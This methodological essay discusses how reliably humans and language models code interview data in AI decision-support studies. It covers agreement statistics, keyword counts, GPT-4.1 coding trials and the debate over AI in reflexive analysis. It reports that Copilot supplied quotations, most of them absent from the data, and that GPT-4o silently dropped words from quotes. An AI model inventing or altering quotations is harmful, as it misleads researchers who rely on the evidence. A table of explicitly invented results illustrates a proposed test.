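Experienced researchers can find it hard to reach an acceptable alpha. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 hospital staff think aloud while trying software that forecasts staffing needs and suggests changes to a shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses. The researchers developed a codebook from the transcripts.

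Four researchers then independently coded interviews reserved for this test. They wanted an alpha above 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions.

| Stage | Alpha |
|---|---|
| First codebook | 0.436 to 0.62 |
| Revised codebook | 0.420 to 0.546 |

Revising the codebook did not help. The team then coded together, discussed their differences and simplified the codebook. At least two researchers coded each of the remaining interviews with the final version. The account of the method gives no alpha for this version, so readers can't tell whether simplifying it solved the problem or whether the coders had only settled their differences on the passages they discussed.

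Agreement may have been difficult because several of the final 15 codes can apply to the same passage, so coders who notice the same problem may still disagree about how many codes it needs. The list includes "pragmatic quality" (how useful and usable the software is), "requirements", "domain knowledge" and several codes for different kinds of explanation. One participant said of the explanations, "I think there's far too much text again", which is a comment on an explanation, on usability and perhaps on what the software needs to do better. Of the 38 passages that Rollwagen and colleagues coded as being about explanations of the advice, 21 also had the code for pragmatic quality.

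### Does coding need agreement?

Many researchers consider coding credible only if coders agree. A single coder who expects explanations to raise trust may see trust in vague comments without noticing the bias, and readers can't easily check hundreds of coding decisions. If a second person applies the same rules and gets the same results, those results must come at least partly from the rules.

Reflexive analysts, who see the researcher's interpretation as part of the method, object that this treats interpretation as measurement. Glessmer (2026) quotes a summary of their position, which rejects "the notion that coding can ever be accurate" because meaning is not fixed within the data. On this view, training coders to agree could remove the more interesting reading of a comment. Glessmer considers it incoherent to combine reflexive analysis with consensus coding, but adds that Braun and Clarke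 care more about researchers thinking through their choices than about everyone following a fixed method.

For *The Trust Paradox*, a reflexive analysis, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which are public rankings of language models. One researcher did all the coding, and the team deliberately did not measure agreement between coders. Instead, the researcher kept notes on their own assumptions, disclosed that they regularly used leaderboards, and sent each participant a summary of the interview to correct.

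These checks can catch a misquoted participant or an undisclosed interest, but they don't show whether another person would have coded the interviews the same way. That matters little for the paper's main interpretation, that people distrust leaderboards but use them as a rough guide. It matters more when Sadeghi and colleagues report that seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from other people, because coding one participant differently would change the figure to six or eight.

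How much coders need to agree therefore depends largely on the claim. Agreement is essential when researchers report counts. A researcher who proposes a new interpretation needs to show the passages that support it and the ones that don't fit, and a high kappa would not make the interpretation right.

### Counting words

Software can apply a rule to every comment the same way, which removes disagreement between coders. Truss and colleagues used this approach to search comments from the 128 people who had seen charts with and without a language model's description. They looked for fragments of words such as "understand", "clear" and "confidence", and called the result "a descriptive keyword count, not a thematic analysis".

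By this count, 66.4% of people mentioned understanding or clarity, 43.0% mentioned trust or confidence, and 5.5% expressed scepticism or said nothing had changed. Many people were probably just repeating words from the question, which asked whether the explanations changed their "understanding" of the model or their "trust" in it, so the first two figures may not show that the descriptions worked.

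The count also ignores negation, so "I still don't understand" would count as mentioning understanding. Because the search matches parts of words, "unclear" counts as a mention of clarity and "unreliable" as a mention of trust. A separate list of phrases such as "less trust" and "no change" was meant to catch negative answers, but it misses those worded differently. In another classification of the same comments, in the paper's appendix, 16.4% fall into the sceptical and no-change groups, about three times as many as the phrase list caught.

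About 44% of the participants gave the same or lower average trust ratings when they saw the descriptions, but a reader who saw only the keyword count would think that almost everyone had benefited. The two figures need not match, because ratings and comments measure different things and some small changes in ratings are noise.

### Language models as coders

A language model can classify "I still don't understand" as negative, and it can code thousands of comments. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested how closely GPT-4.1, an older model, matched human experts in coding 72 interviews with mathematics teachers. Coders rated whether each teacher showed no, partial or explicit evidence of understanding each of four mathematical ideas. Two experts scored the interviews independently, then discussed their differences until they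 agreed.

The researchers used 12 interviews to develop their instructions and the other 60 to test them. They compared eight versions, five of which appear below. All of them gave the model examples of coded interviews.

| Instructions | Scores that matched the experts | Kappa | Interviews with all four scores right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 69% | 0.43 | 28% |
| First draft, with reasoning steps | 63% | 0.36 | 27% |
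| Refined | 76% | 0.49 | 33% |
| Refined, with reasoning steps | 80% | 0.60 | 47% |
| Refined, with reasoning steps and a majority vote of ten runs | 81% | 0.61 | 45% |

Refining the instructions helped in every version. Asking the model to reason in steps helped only with the refined instructions. With the first draft of the instructions, it made the results worse, perhaps because the model was reasoning carefully from unclear definitions. Even the best version got all four scores right for fewer than half of the interviews.

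A small trial can also make coding look more reliable than it is. Tang and colleagues required a kappa above 0.61 on five interviews before the main test. The refined instructions met that threshold, but without reasoning steps they reached only 0.49 on the 60 new interviews.

The model also looked less reliable by kappa than by simple agreement. With the refined instructions and no reasoning steps, it matched the experts on 93% of scores for one mathematical idea, but kappa was only 0.20. Taking the majority vote of ten runs raised agreement to 97% and kappa to 0.49. A person can check the decisions that vary between runs, but this won't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

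A kappa of about 0.6 is not necessarily bad by human standards. The four researchers in the nurse-scheduling study did no better on the interviews they coded, although their task was quite different and they measured agreement with alpha instead of kappa.

Another approach is to have two AI coders debate their disagreements, as human coders do. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, tested this on learning dialogues, human-rights cases, interview answers and medical abstracts. Coding was more accurate with shorter codebooks, and also when the AI coders argued intensely without settling their differences. Agreement between them may therefore be a poor sign that a code is right. The models acknowledged each other's views and suggested alternatives, but were weak at asking clarifying questions. In the nurse-scheduling study, the human coders needed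 a joint session to find out what they each meant by the codes.

Researchers who check an AI's coding are themselves using AI decision support. The AI coders in Kim and Mitchell's experiment had to justify each code. A fluent justification could lead a busy researcher to accept a wrong code, much as it could lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. To avoid this, researchers can code a sample before they see the AI's answers.

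### Invented quotations and shallow themes

Building themes is harder than applying a codebook, and early attempts to have a chatbot do the whole task went badly. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot five health research datasets for which human researchers had already published analyses. In September 2024, they used a single prompt to ask for codes, themes, supporting quotations and a summary of up to 800 words, and Copilot replied within about two minutes.

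| Average share of quotations | Published human analyses | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Not in the data | 14.8% | 57.5% |

Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. The results varied greatly between datasets, so the averages are rough. The 14.8% for human researchers may be too high, because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews, and a real quotation from the other 39 would have looked invented. In *Correction* (2025), Jowsey and colleagues replaced the incorrect supplementary tables of quotations and themes.

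De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blamed much of this failure on the use of a single prompt. De Paoli took one of the five datasets, interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot had produced eight quotations from it, none accurate and seven invented. De Paoli had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes and then group them into themes. De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations GPT-4o produced and traced all 21 to the interviews.

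But four of the 21 had words missing. In one, a practitioner complained that there was no childcare "or school holidays or whatever" and went on to say that this was a basic service "we need to be able to provide". The model turned this into "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". De Paoli compares this to the trimming researchers do when they write up results, but the model's version runs two thoughts together without marking the omission.

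De Paoli changed both the model and the procedure, so the test can't show which change improved the results. It does show that some language models can do what Copilot failed to do in 2024. The evidence on themes is weaker than the evidence on quotations, because De Paoli alone judged which themes matched the published analysis, mostly by their names.

Accurate quotations don't guarantee a good analysis. *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis* (2025) describes a paper on mentoring written by a language model, with themes such as "challenges faced" and "personal and professional growth". The interpretations were often superficial, and the theme on motivation mostly repeated generic reasons for becoming a mentor. By Braun and Clarke's distinction, these categories look more like topic summaries than themes.

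### The refusal and the replies

Some researchers would reject AI coding even if it were accurate. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) is a statement from 419 researchers in 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis requires a subjective researcher who can reflect on their own position, and that a language model cannot be one. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. According to De Paoli, they reject AI at every phase, including initial coding.

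*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin, 2025) rejects generative AI for qualitative research in general, citing incorrect outputs, poor documentation and the secrecy of the companies that make the models.

In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply that rejecting AI completely could prevent methods from developing and isolate qualitative research from other fields. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares many of the critics' concerns, including meaning, bias and environmental harm, but does not think they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led analysis. De Paoli wants researchers to test whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human one.

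More tests will not settle the whole dispute. Better models and procedures could answer the objection that outputs are incorrect, and De Paoli's result suggests that they already do in part. But a kappa of 0.95 would not persuade someone who believes that reflexive analysis is a person's considered response to what others have said, since they don't judge human analysts by kappa either. This second objection is much weaker when a researcher only wants to apply a fixed codebook to 5,000 short comments.

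### Praise that did not change decisions

Even perfectly reliable coding shows only what people said. To know why they followed an AI's advice, people would have to know what they would have done without the explanation, but they usually see only one version of each case. A doctor who says a heatmap was decisive is therefore partly guessing. People may also forget what they were thinking, or give a reason that makes them sound careful. In the experiment with product reviews, people underestimated how much AI summaries had influenced them.

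The nurse-scheduling study included comments, decisions and eye-tracking from the same people. Each participant accepted or declined six suggested schedule changes with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Of 49 coded passages about explanations, 32 were positive, 13 neutral and four negative. Five participants said they were more willing to act on the advice.

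| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the advice | 19% | 24% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the schedule | 73% | 65% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how many suggestions people accepted or on their confidence. Rollwagen and colleagues think people used the explanations as reassurance and checked the schedule less. That is possible, but reading longer text would also lower the schedule's share of viewing time, even if people checked the schedule just as carefully. The researchers found no reliable change in the total time people spent looking at the schedule.

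The interviewer's phrasing may also have prompted some of the praise. For one participant, the evidence that explanations increased trust was a "Yes" to the question "Did the explanations help to improve trust in the AI as well?"

Explanations might still have helped people accept better suggestions without changing how many they accepted overall. Rollwagen and colleagues did not classify the suggestions as right or wrong, so they could not test this. They also compared group averages, which do not show whether the five people who said they were more willing to act on the advice accepted more of it.

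### What comments can reveal

Comments were more informative when people described what they were looking at. The nurse-scheduling software showed forecasts with shaded bands, and a wider band meant more uncertainty. When the researchers asked which days were most or least uncertain, people often chose the wrong ones. Their comments showed that they were looking for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. Participants only had to say what they saw, which the researchers could compare with the right answer, and did not have to explain what had caused their behaviour.

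Comments can also reveal problems that a questionnaire misses. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues followed 43 software-engineering students who used AI in a semester-long team project (*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, 2026). The survey's closed questions did not reveal how deeply some students had come to rely on AI. In written answers and group discussions, students described handing decisions to AI until they were stuck with code they could not understand, which made them rely on AI even more. They also spoke of shame and frustration.

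These accounts give researchers something to look for, but they are self-reports and may be mistaken. Cassee and colleagues suggest that deadlines and unfamiliar technology pushed students towards AI, but a student who struggled for other reasons might also blame the deadline. To test whether deadlines have this effect, researchers could compare how often students accept faulty code under tight and relaxed deadlines.

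### Testing a theme against decisions

Researchers can test whether a theme describes more than how people talk by comparing each person's comments with their decisions on right and wrong advice. Kraft and colleagues did this informally for one sleep scorer, who praised the AI and had also added false arousals at its suggestion. Neither they nor Rollwagen and colleagues compared comments with decisions systematically for all participants.

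The sleep scorers' comments could support two themes, that explanations serve as a second opinion or that they relieve doubt. A test might work like this:

1. People judge each case alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The researchers know which advice is right.
2. The software shows explanations for a random half of the cases.
3. Before people learn any results, they describe how they used the explanations.
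4. Coders who have not seen the decisions assign each person's description to a theme.
5. The researchers compare how often people in each group switched to right and wrong advice.

The invented results below would support both themes. They cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Theme in the person's comments | Advice | Switched without explanations | Switched with explanations |
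|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Right | 55% | 60% |
| Second opinion | Wrong | 30% | 20% |
| Relief from doubt | Right | 50% | 70% |
| Relief from doubt | Wrong | 45% | 65% |

Among people who described a second opinion, switching to right advice is more common than switching to wrong advice by 25 percentage points without explanations and 40 points with them. Among those who described relief from doubt, explanations increase switching to both right and wrong advice, and the gap stays at five points.

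The cases without explanations are essential. If the first group had a gap of 40 points there too, they would just be good at judging advice, and their comments would describe a habit they already had. Even the invented results would not prove that treating an explanation as a second opinion improves decisions, because people who do so may differ in other ways, such as experience. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the participants to use explanations this way.

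Unreliable coding would make a real difference between groups harder to find. In the example, explanations widen the gap by 15 points in one group and don't change it in the other. If the groups are the same size and the coders put a quarter of each in the wrong one, the apparent effects become about 11 and 4 points, which halves the difference between the groups. Because of these coding errors, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the themes are unrelated to behaviour.
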